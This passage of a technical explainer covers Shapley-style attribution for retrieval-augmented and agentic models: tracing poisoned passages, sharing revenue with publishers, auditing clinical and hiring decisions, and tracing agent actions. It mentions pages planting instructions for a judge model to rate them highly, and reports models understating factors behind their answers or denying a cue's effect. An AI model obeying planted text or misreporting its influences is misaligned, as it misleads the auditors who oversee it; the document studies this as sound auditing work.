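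A text can cause a bad answer without being false or malicious. Suppose a medical leaflet correctly gives a dose for adults, and the model recommends that dose for a child. The leaflet would get a high score, and deleting it would probably change the answer, but the model made the error. A high score therefore doesn't show that somebody planted the text. To establish that, an investigator also has to read the text and find out where it came from.

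A detector can help with the second question once tracing has shortened the list of passages. DataSentinel, a program that looks for injected instructions, flagged every long document in one test, including the harmless ones. Given only the three passages that AttnTrace scored highest, it flagged 6% of the harmless documents and missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on their type.

False alarms matter more when a company checks every answer than when it investigates a known failure. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports detection rates above 90% for nearly all the models tested, and reports that suitable settings can keep false alarm rates below 10%. Suppose a system catches 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, and faces an attack in one case out of 100. Among 1,000 cases, it would raise about nine correct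 alarms and 99 false ones. When an answer is already known to be false, an attack is much more likely to have occurred, so a smaller share of the alarms would be false at the same error rates.

The size of the parts being scored also affects which text gets blamed. If an attacker inserts one false sentence into an otherwise accurate passage, a score for the whole passage covers both, and deleting the passage removes true information from the database. Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, searches the logged passages for the shortest stretch of text that explains the error. It masks a suspected stretch, keeps the words around it, and runs the model again to see whether the false answer disappears. In tests on their own benchmark, with five families of attack and six models, they report that it achieved the best balance between finding planted words and not blaming harmless ones. The method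 works only if the operator kept the log.

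## Dividing credit among retrieved documents

An investigator tracing a false answer needs a short list of suspect texts, but a company that wants to pay publishers for the pages behind its answers needs an amount for every page, across millions of ordinary answers. Several publishers have sued search companies over lost visits, because readers who get an answer on the search page have less reason to open the sites it draws on. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites an estimate from the marketing agency Seer Interactive that people click on ordinary results 62% less often when Google's AI Overviews are present. Some companies already share revenue, including ProRata.AI, which gives half of its revenue to its sources but hasn't published how it scores them.

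The division must satisfy efficiency because the company is sharing out a fixed sum. If the company earns ten cents from a query and gives half to the sources, it can calculate each document's share by multiplying five cents by the document's Shapley value and dividing by the sum of all the values. Leave-one-out scores don't allow this because they can all be zero when documents repeat each other.

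The value function usually changes too. A company pays for useful answers, so the value of a set of documents is typically a language model's grade for an answer written from that set. This makes exact scores very expensive. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) computed them for summaries of eight Amazon reviews. Each query required 255 summaries, each graded four times, for a total cost of about $1.30. The search company Perplexity reported 400 million monthly queries in 2025. At $1.30 per query, scoring them would have cost $520 million a month, when the company's revenue was about $100 million a year.

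### MaxShapley

MaxShapley avoids writing new answers. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and drops repetitions.
2. The model rates how well each source supports each key point, from 0 to 1.
3. On each key point, a set of sources is worth the highest rating of any source in it. The set's total value is a weighted sum over the key points, with equal weights in the tests.
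4. A short calculation gives the exact Shapley values for each key point. Additivity allows the program to add them up, using the same weights.

Suppose three sources support a key point with ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Together they are worth 0.9, the highest rating, which we can divide into three layers. All three sources reach the first 0.2, two reach the next 0.3, and only the best reaches the last 0.4. If we add the sources in random order, the first one that reaches a layer adds the whole layer. Every source that reaches the layer is equally likely to be first, so those sources share the credit for it equally.

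| Layer | Source rated 0.2 | Source rated 0.5 | Source rated 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Shapley value | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.617 |

With six sources and five key points, the method needs 30 ratings, which take six model calls if the model rates each source on all the points at once. The method also works with closed models that return only text.

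Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets, each with six sources that two people had labelled as relevant or irrelevant. For comparison, they computed brute-force Shapley values by having the model answer from every subset of sources and grade each answer. MaxShapley used less than 6% as many tokens. They report a rank correlation above 0.5 with the brute-force values and an overlap above 0.85 with the human labels. The overlap is the number of sources identified as relevant by both MaxShapley and the human labels, divided by the number identified by either. If two of the six sources are relevant, picking two at random gives an average overlap of 0.24.

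The results were weaker on harder material. The rank correlation was moderate on MS MARCO, the dataset closest to everyday web searches. The average overlap was above 0.70 on the full set of 2,417 MuSiQue questions, some of which combine more facts.

Brute force is also an unreliable standard, because the grader can score nearly identical answers very differently. In one case, it gave 1.0 to an answer that said Connie May Fowler "was a memoirist" and 0.3 to a nearly identical one that said "definitely a memoirist". Each answer got the same grade in all ten runs. MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than brute force did on two of the three datasets, perhaps because it doesn't depend on grades for many slightly different answers.

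MaxShapley never removes a source, so its scores show which sources support the answer, not which ones caused it. A page that repeats what the model already learned in training still gets full credit.

### What the maximum leaves out

Taking the highest rating rules out synergy within a key point, because it assumes that two sources never support the point better together than the better one does alone. Suppose the answer about height has one key point, "Alice is taller than Charlie", and the model rates text C at 1 and texts A and B at 0. C then gets all the credit. If C were missing, no text would get any, even though A and B together are enough for the answer.

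If the model instead splits the answer into "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", A and B each get half the credit and C gets nothing. Neither split reproduces the Shapley values from removal, which were 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Patel and colleagues prompt the model for the pieces of information behind the answer, which favours the second split.

The assumption does less harm when each source supplies a different fact. For example, one test question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film. The key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. If a different article supports each point, each article gets half the credit, as it would if the answer required both. But the first step still largely determines which sources get credit. In a test with 30 questions per dataset,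 keeping repeated key points changed the average overlap with human labels by 0.02 to 0.13.

### Cluster Shapley

Ye and Yoganarasimhan keep the real summaries and reduce the number of players instead. Their method, Cluster Shapley, assumes that documents with similar content deserve similar credit:

1. Compute an embedding of what each document says about the query.
2. Group the documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen distance, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
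3. Join the documents in each group into one, and compute Shapley values for the groups by writing and grading a summary for every combination of groups.
4. Divide each group's value equally among its documents.

For a question about the quality of a game controller, grouping similar reviews before computing Shapley values turned eight reviews into six groups and reduced the number of summaries needed from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price without giving details had exact Shapley values of 0.59 and 0.53. They were placed in the same group, and each received a value of 0.58.

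The error for a document in a group of g documents has the bound

|estimated value − exact value| ≤ b + δ/g

Here δ is the largest error in any group's value, and b is the gap between the document's exact value and an equal share of its group's exact value. The bound separates these two sources of error, but a company can't use it to predict how large the error will be, because b depends on the exact values that the method is meant to avoid calculating.

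Grouping can also change the score of a document that stays on its own. Suppose the model needs either text C or both texts A and B to produce the answer. Scored separately, C gets 2/3 and A and B get 1/6 each. If A and B are grouped, that group and C get 1/2 each, and A and B split their half into 1/4 each.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on 48 queries about 24 Amazon products, with eight reviews per query. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and graded them from 0 to 10. The average exact Shapley value was 1.08 points. The table compares Cluster Shapley with two simple rules, which divide credit equally or in proportion to how closely each review matches the query.

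| Method | Average error in points | Average percentage error | Summaries needed, relative to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 158% | almost none |
| Shares by relevance | 0.34 | 32% | almost none |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.70 | 0.23 | 26% | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.50 | 0.19 | 21% | 18% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.20 | 0.09 | 12% | 60% |

The 158% figure makes equal shares look worse than they are. Both simple rules are off by nearly the same number of points, about 30% of the average value, so the difference in percentages must come mostly from reviews with very low values. If a summary graded 8.7 earns its reviewers five cents in total, an error of 0.33 points changes the payment for a review by about a fifth of a cent.

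Cluster Shapley is most useful when a company can generate only a few summaries. With so few, its error was around 0.2 points, while random orders and KernelSHAP had errors above 0.4, which is worse than giving every document an equal share. Above about 150 summaries, the methods performed about equally well. The number of summaries Cluster Shapley saves also depends on how much the documents repeat each other, and product reviews probably repeat each other more than most web pages do.

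### Search rank and actual use

Dividing credit by relevance makes sense only if the model uses the documents that the search component ranks highest. Randl and colleagues checked this by comparing search rankings with Shapley scores for ten retrieved documents, using three sets of questions, two search models and three language models. Depending on the combination, the top search result was outside the three documents with the highest Shapley scores for 16 to 77.5% of questions. The document with the highest Shapley score was outside the top three search results for 15 to 83%.

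Two unrelated rankings of ten documents would give 70% on both measures. On PopQA, a set of questions about single facts, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had rates of 72 to 83%, so the search rank didn't indicate which documents they used. The search may still have been good, because several documents may have contained the same fact, or the models may have known it already. But a publisher paid by search rank would often be paid for a document that made little difference.

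Randl and colleagues also propose a single measure of agreement, called WARG. A document counts as used if its share of the positive credit is more than 1.5 times an equal share, or 15% for ten documents. WARG is the average search score of the used documents minus that of the others, divided by the largest difference possible for that number of used documents. If the search scores run from 10 down to 1 and the model uses the first and third results, the difference is 9 − 4.625 = 4.375. The largest possible difference is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so WARG is 0.875.

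Answers that contained a correct label had high WARG scores more than twice as often as low ones on PopQA, and more than four times as often on a set of questions with several answers. An operator could therefore check answers with low scores, but a model can also follow a top-ranked page that is wrong.

### Shapley scores for shortening a prompt

Shapley scores can also help decide which text the model reads. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use them to remove sentences from long prompts. To avoid many calls to a language model, they trained a network with about three million parameters to value any set of sentences from their embeddings and the question. Training pushed the Shapley values of sentences people marked as evidence above those of irrelevant sentences. For a new question, the program estimates the Shapley values from 50 random orders of the sentences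 and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

The total error is at most the bound for sampling orders plus twice the network's largest error. With ten sentences and values between 0 and 1, sampling 50 orders guarantees only that the sampling error is below about 0.49, at 95% confidence. In one test, it took about 400 orders for Shapley scores to identify more of the evidence than leave-one-out scores did.

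The method ranked evidence above irrelevant sentences about 95% of the time on two datasets and 93% on a third, better than all the methods it was compared with. On HotpotQA it scored 78%, slightly below the search formula BM25 at 79%. The network had not been trained on HotpotQA, so its success may depend on similar training data. On MuSiQue, better rankings didn't reliably lead to better answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to imprecise labels.

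Keeping the highest-scoring sentences can also waste space on copies, so a fair division of credit is not always a good guide to what to keep. Suppose one fact is worth 1 and appears in two sentences, and a second fact is worth 0.4 and appears in one. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Keeping the two highest-scoring sentences would keep both copies, for a total value of 1, while keeping one copy and the second fact would give 1.4.

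### Copied pages and text written for the judge

When scores determine payments, publishers have a reason to raise their scores. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that the Shapley value discourages duplication because each copy gets little credit, but a publisher who owns all the copies collects the total. In the MaxShapley example, suppose the publisher of the source rated 0.5 posts the page twice and the search retrieves both copies. Each copy gets 0.15, so the publisher's total rises from 0.217 to 0.30. The best source's score falls from 0.617 to 0.55, even though the source hasn't changed.

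Cluster Shapley partly protects against publishers copying their own pages, because copies usually fall into the same group. A publisher whose page was alone in its group gains nothing by copying it. But if the group also contains one rival page, adding a copy raises the publisher's share of the group's value from one half to two thirds. Copies can also push rivals out of the search results, and neither method credits pages that the search didn't retrieve.

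A company can remove most of the incentive by treating all of a publisher's pages as one source. The two copies in the example would then earn 0.217 together, as before. A publisher could still spread copies over several websites under different names.

Patel and colleagues also describe a version of their method that gives extra credit for corroboration. For instance, a second source that fully supports a key point could raise the point's value from 1 to 1.5. This makes sense for independent reports, but it would increase the reward for copying. They suggest merging near-duplicates first or capping the reward.

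Splitting a page has less predictable effects. If a page supports two key points and its publisher moves each to its own page, the publisher earns the same total under MaxShapley, which scores the points separately. If the split leaves neither page fully supporting a point, the ratings and the payment fall. Under Cluster Shapley, the publisher earns more by splitting a page if both halves stay in a group with a rival's page, since each document in a group gets an equal share.

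MaxShapley is more exposed than Cluster Shapley to text written to raise a page's rating, because its judge model reads the publisher's page directly. A page could include an instruction to rate it at 1, or state likely answers in the form the judge rates highly. In Cluster Shapley the judge reads only the summary, so the text has to affect the summary first. Patel and colleagues leave resistance to manipulation for future work. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that manipulation is difficult because platforms keep their search and summary methods secret, but a publisher who receives payments can change a page and see whether the payments rise. Secrecy also prevents honest publishers from checking that they were paid correctly.

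Even without manipulation, the division may discourage expensive work. If a newspaper breaks a story and nine other sites rewrite it, and all ten pages support the answer equally well, MaxShapley gives each a tenth of the credit. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that the Shapley value does not account for the cost of producing a text, so a report from a war zone can earn the same as one about a local film screening. A company that wants to reward original reporting would need a separate rule, such as giving a larger share to whoever published first.

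## Auditing decisions, stated reasons and agents

A hospital or bank that uses a language model to make decisions may have to show what those decisions were based on. The model may have used information it should have ignored, or given a reason that had little to do with the decision. If the model also acts through tools, an auditor may want to know which message led it to act.

### Words that give the answer away

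Hospitals would like to predict which patients will go home the day after surgery. A model can learn to do this from doctors' notes, but the notes often contain the plan itself, in phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model that looks for such phrases repeats the doctor's decision and may have learned little about the patient's recovery. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used SHAP to find these words and train a model without them. Their data covered 1,956 spine operations at one medical centre, and 438 of the patients went home the next day. The audit had four steps:

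1. Train BioClinicalBERT, a small model for medical text, to predict from the notes who will go home the next day.
2. Compute SHAP scores for the words in the training notes.
3. Flag a word if its average score is among the highest and it also appears on a list of discharge terms drawn up in advance, such as "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
4. Replace the flagged words in the training notes with a mask token, and train the same model again.

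The test notes stayed unchanged, so both models saw the same evidence when they made their predictions.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (chance of ranking a patient who went home the next day above one who stayed) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Recall (share of next-day discharges that the model predicted) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Precision (share of predicted next-day discharges that happened) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
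| Brier score (average squared error of the probabilities, lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model missed more of the early discharges, but its probabilities were closer to what happened. For comparison, predicting the overall rate of 22% for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.17.

Cho and colleagues interpret the change as weaker reliance on the shortcut. That is plausible, but they did not train a comparison model with randomly chosen words masked, so masking of any kind might have made the model more cautious. They also point out that the model could learn to use the mask token as a clue. A more direct test would mask the flagged words in the test notes and measure how much the original model's predictions change.

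The selection of notes may have created part of the shortcut. The researchers dropped all notes from the day before discharge onwards for patients who stayed longer, but kept notes from the day before discharge for patients who went home the day after their operation, since that was the day of the operation itself. A correct "home tomorrow" could therefore remain only in the notes of patients who left early. SHAP scores can show that the model relies on "tomorrow", but an auditor has to examine the data to find out why the word is informative.

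Whether the model should ignore such words depends on its purpose. A surgeon's plan is useful for forecasting how many beds will be free, but not for an independent judgement of whether a patient is ready to leave. The notes may not be needed at all, since a tree-based model that used only coded records, such as procedures and demographics, had an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042, better than either text model.

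### Flipping one cue

Because a flagged word also had to be on the list, the audit could not have found a shortcut that nobody expected. When an auditor already knows what to look for, paired prompts take less computation. The auditor writes two versions of each case that differ only in the suspected cue, runs both, and compares the decisions. This takes two model calls per case and works with models that return only text.

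Suppose an auditor runs 200 job applications, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In 30 pairs, the model accepts only the man, and in 10 pairs only the woman. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The acceptance rates differ by 10 percentage points, but the decision changed for 20% of the applications. With 20 pairs in each direction, the acceptance rates would be equal, but just as many decisions would have changed, so the auditor should report both numbers. Running the same version of each application twice shows how many of the changes come from randomness.

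In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used a version with three prompts. In one of their tasks, a model chooses which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. They ran each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue reversed to favour the other. Most cues were single sentences, for instance about the user's preference or a survey result.

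Across three benchmarks and five families of models, a cue shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the prompt shifted them by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The most extreme case was a DeepSeek model that chose one option 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would do changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence favoured.

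Testing cues in both directions matters. On two of the benchmarks, the models often had no detectable preference without a cue, but in about 40% of these cases they were easier to push one way than the other. Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% on one benchmark, 10.5% on another and 0.2% on the third went against the cue.

A paired test gives direct evidence that a cue changes decisions in the cases tested, but it does not measure the effect of cues the auditor did not vary. A model that ignores names might still infer an applicant's gender from a women's college or a gap in employment.

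### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Someone who receives an unwelcome decision may simply ask the model for its reason. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a measure called CC-SHAP that compares the inputs behind an answer with those behind its explanation:

1. Estimate with SHAP how much each input token contributed to the answer.
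2. Ask the model to explain the answer, and estimate how much the same input tokens contributed to each token of the explanation.
3. Put the scores on a common scale by dividing them by the sum of their absolute values. If a text has several tokens, average the scores over them.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the scores for the answer and those for the explanation. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the inputs had the same relative influence on both.

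In the example of the three texts about height, the Shapley values for the answer are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. If the model explains that Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie, the explanation might depend equally on A and B and not at all on C. The similarity would then be 1/3. The explanation is logically sound but leaves out C, which has the most credit for the answer.

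Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models of the time, including Llama 2 and GPT-2, on five tasks with 100 examples each. On three of these tasks, the average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so the models mostly used the input quite differently when answering than when explaining their answers. Each example took about four minutes.

Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, not faithfulness, because a model could use the same inputs in different ways for the answer and the explanation. A more basic problem for an audit is that CC-SHAP measures which inputs influenced the wording of an explanation, not whether its claims are true. If an applicant's gender strongly influenced both a rejection and its explanation, the score would be high even if the explanation mentioned only experience.

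### Why every factor needs some chance of a check

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's claims about which factors influenced its answer. The model answers a question and rates the influence of each factor in the input from 0 to 1. The researchers then replace one factor at a time and count how often the answer changes.

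In one example, Helen and John face hard maths questions in a job interview. Helen does badly, while John does well and gets the job. When asked who is good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro named John. It rated the influence of the candidates' identity, here their gender, at 0, but replacing the identities changed its answer every time.

The rating was wrong, but this result alone doesn't show that the model is biased. If the replacement exchanged the two names, Helen became the one who did well, and naming her was correct. Replacing the candidates' behaviour had no effect, which is stranger, because exchanging who did well should also change the correct answer. Either the replacement left the decisive sentence intact, or the model ignored the change, which would suggest that it relied on a stereotype. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by recording whether the model chose the person who did well,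 regardless of the name.

The example also shows the danger of using the model's own ratings to choose which factors to test. Each factor takes several model calls to test, so an auditor limited to a small number of calls might test only the highly rated factors and never check one rated 0.

If the auditor also scores the model on its ratings, this rule rewards silence. Zhang and colleagues score a checked factor by the squared difference between its rating p and the measured share of changed answers. If the true share is Δ and the auditor makes n replacements, the expected loss is

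(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term is measurement noise, which no rating can reduce. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three replacements. If the auditor checks the factor, a truthful rating of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.083, and a rating of 0 has an expected loss of 0.333. But if the auditor checks only factors with positive ratings, a rating of 0 loses nothing. If the auditor instead checks each factor with a fixed probability, whatever its rating, the noise adds the same expected loss to every rating, and the truthful rating has the lowest expected loss.

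Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that spreads some checks evenly over all factors and assigns the rest by rating. In their simulation, an agent that always maximises its score rated 63% of factors truthfully when all checks followed the ratings, and about 98% when 10% of the checks were spread evenly.

A reserve of 10% will not always be enough. Suppose two of five factors change the answer half the time, the other three never do, and each check uses three replacements. Under the paper's formula, the evenly spread reserve must then exceed 45% for truthful ratings to score higher than a report of all zeros. A 10% reserve works when most factors change the answer either always or never, because the noise is then close to zero.

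Real models followed these incentives mainly when they were shown the expected score of each possible report. They then almost always chose zeros under the rule that rewards silence and the truthful report under fixed chances. When given only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that current models hide factors strategically. But a model can also be mistaken about its own behaviour, and checks that follow its ratings would miss those mistakes too.

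Blandfort and colleagues found a similar gap between what models report and what they do. They asked models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect in 78% of trials. Results differed by model, and DeepSeek acknowledged the effect in 92% of its few such trials.

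Many of the denials could still be true. If a cue raises the share of trials that end with one option from 50% to 65%, about 50 of every 65 such trials might have ended the same way without the cue. An auditor has to repeat a decision with and without the cue to judge a denial about it.

### Tracing an agent's action

An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, for example to look up a customer's order or cancel a flight. By the time it acts, its prompt may contain company policy, messages from the user, tool results and its own earlier text. The question of what led to an action can have several correct answers. For example, an airline's agent might cancel a booking because of the policy and the customer's confirmation, and get the booking number from an earlier message.

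*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes the auditor's question part of the input. Its benchmark, A3Bench, has 1,396 questions about recorded runs from customer service and from agent security tests. Each question has one labelled source, plus any later steps that carry its information to the action.

Their method ranks the steps with a small open model, so it needs no access to the model that acted:

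1. Describe an alternative action that lacks the detail in question. For a question about a booking number, the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that number.
2. Show the small model the recorded run and let it choose between the actual action and the alternative, labelled A and B. Take the difference between the log-probabilities of the two labels, then swap the labels and average the two results.
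3. Compute the gradient of this difference with respect to each token's embedding, and add up the absolute values.
4. Multiply each token's result by e^(R/τ), where R is the cosine similarity between the token and the question, and the constant τ controls how much this similarity counts.
5. Add up the results within each step of the run, and divide by the square root of its number of tokens so that long steps have less of an advantage.

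The method takes two model calls and one backward pass, compared with an average of 41 calls for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. It also ranked sources better than both on most measures, but it alone used the auditor's question, so the comparison is uneven.

The full system combines three small models. If they agree on the top step, the system returns that step. Otherwise a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates. The table compares how often the full system and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the labelled source. Sonnet, which read the whole run, was the best of the large commercial models in the test.

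| Question about the action | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy was it based on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in it come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The small models did worst at identifying the source of a value, usually because they chose a later mention. In one run, a tool result supplied the ZIP code 77242, which the agent used to update an order and then used again in the action under audit. The system picked the update instead of the tool result. For exact values like this, a plain search for the first occurrence might work better.

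GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people reviewed them. In 17.6% of cases, at least one reviewer questioned the source, and another step was also plausible. Liu and colleagues state that the traces describe the visible record and do not establish what caused the model to act. A3Bench therefore tests whether a method can trace an action through that record. To establish a cause, an auditor still has to remove the step and observe the effect.

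### Replaying the run or scoring the recorded text

Removing an early step from an agent's run is harder than removing a document from a single prompt, because the agent wrote everything after that step with it in context. The auditor can keep the later text as recorded or rerun the agent from that point.

Suppose a tool returns a customer's ZIP code, the agent copies the code into a note, and the final action uses the code. The agent can get the code right from either the tool result or the note. The table gives the probability of the original action after each removal, simplified to 0 or 1.

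| Removed step | Later text kept as recorded | Run replayed from that point |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 1 | 0 |
| Agent's note | 1 | 1 |

With the recorded text, the two steps are redundant, so both leave-one-out scores are 0 and each step has a Shapley value of 1/2. In a replay without the tool result, the agent never learns the code and cannot write it in the note, so the action changes. The replay shows that the tool result is the origin, while the recorded text shows only that the last step could have used either source.

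Another method uses only one order from the Shapley calculation. It adds the steps in the order they occurred and measures how much each step changes the probability of the recorded action. In this example, the tool result would get all the credit. In Liu and colleagues' test, this method ranked the labelled source first in at most 26% of cases, less often than leave-one-out did, perhaps because a step often matters only together with later ones.

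Replays test whether the action would have happened without the step, which is what most people want to know, but they take far more computation. In a run of 23 steps, replaying everything after step 5 takes 18 new steps. Testing step 5 with twenty replays that include it and twenty that leave it out therefore takes 720 steps.

The agent also needs a safe copy of its environment, because an auditor can't repeat a real action, such as cancelling a booking, in every replay. The copy can return recorded results when the agent repeats a call, but if the agent takes a different path, someone has to simulate the results. The agent can also take the same action in a replay for a different reason. An auditor can save effort by scoring the recorded text first and replaying the run only for the highest-scoring inputs, but should also include the first appearance of any important value, because its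 score may be close to zero.

### Credit among several agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, such as one that finds evidence and another that writes the answer. To compute exact Shapley values for the agents, an investigator would have to run the system with every subset of them. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that such reruns also change what the remaining agents write. Their method works from the record of one run:

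1. List the points in the final answer that earn marks under a grading scheme.
2. Let a language model trace each point back through the messages, noting which agents introduced, passed on or combined the information.
3. Find the smallest groups of agents whose messages are enough to support each point.
4. Treat these groups as a game, and divide the marks for each point by the Shapley value.

Suppose one agent finds a fact, a second rewords it, and a third writes the answer from the original wording. The rewording was unnecessary, so the first and third agents each get half the credit.

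Jiang and colleagues compared their method's results with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents. The rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. Their method took an average of 13.7 model calls per question instead of 95.9. But the three agents worked independently, so removing one did not change what the others wrote. The test confirms the arithmetic and most of the tracing, but it does not cover agents that influence each other, which is the difficulty that motivated the method.

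They also tested four systems in which the agents depend on each other. Exact values are not available for these systems, so they inserted errors into each agent's messages and measured how far the final score fell. For medium and strong errors, the drops had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the method's credits. For weak errors, the correlation was 0.61. When they removed each agent instead, it was 0.81.

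Some agents contributed little content but could still make the whole system fail when their messages contained errors. An auditor looking for weak points therefore needs the error test as well as the credits. Removal can also understate the contributions of two agents that supply the same information. The method can in principle credit both, but a recurring mistake was to overlook one of two parallel routes.

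### Long chains of reasoning

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the auditor again has to choose between replaying the model and keeping the recorded text. Suppose a document states a dose, the reasoning quotes it, and the answer repeats it. If the auditor deletes the document but keeps the reasoning, the answer remains almost certain, so the document scores close to zero. To measure the document's whole effect, the auditor has to let the model reason again without it.

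With ten documents, scoring the recorded text takes 11 model calls. If the reasoning is 10,000 tokens long, replaying it 20 times for each of the 11 versions generates 2.2 million tokens. But replay needs only the final answers, so an outside auditor can use it even when the vendor keeps the reasoning hidden.

An auditor may also ask whether the model's reasoning determined its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank describe four tests that Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023. One cuts the reasoning short and another replaces it with dots, and in both the model then answers immediately. A third inserts a mistake and the fourth rewords the beginning, and in these the model rewrites the rest of the reasoning before it answers.

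If the model gives the same answer despite a mistake in its reasoning, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. But Parcalabescu and Frank note that the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly in the original experiments, so the models may have been able to answer from the question alone. A model that rewrites the rest of the reasoning may also notice and correct the mistake, which is a sign of careful reasoning. The tests also give conflicting results. On one set of common-sense questions, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters counted as faithful in 11% of cases when the researchers cut its reasoning short and in 77% when they reworded it.

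### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

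Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The article covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect also depends on when the Act's rules for classifying those systems apply. Anyone relying on the article should check both dates in the current text of the Act.

Article 86 does not prescribe Shapley values, paired prompts or any other technique. For a rejected applicant, the most useful evidence is probably a paired test on the applicant's own file, which can show whether changing one detail changes the model's output. A test on 200 other applications is better evidence of discrimination in general, but it can't explain this rejection. The model's own account of its reasons is a poor basis for an explanation unless someone has tested that account.

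Audits of agents also depend on records. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but it does not expressly require the log to contain the full text of every prompt and tool result. Without that text, an auditor cannot score the recorded run or replay it from the step in question.
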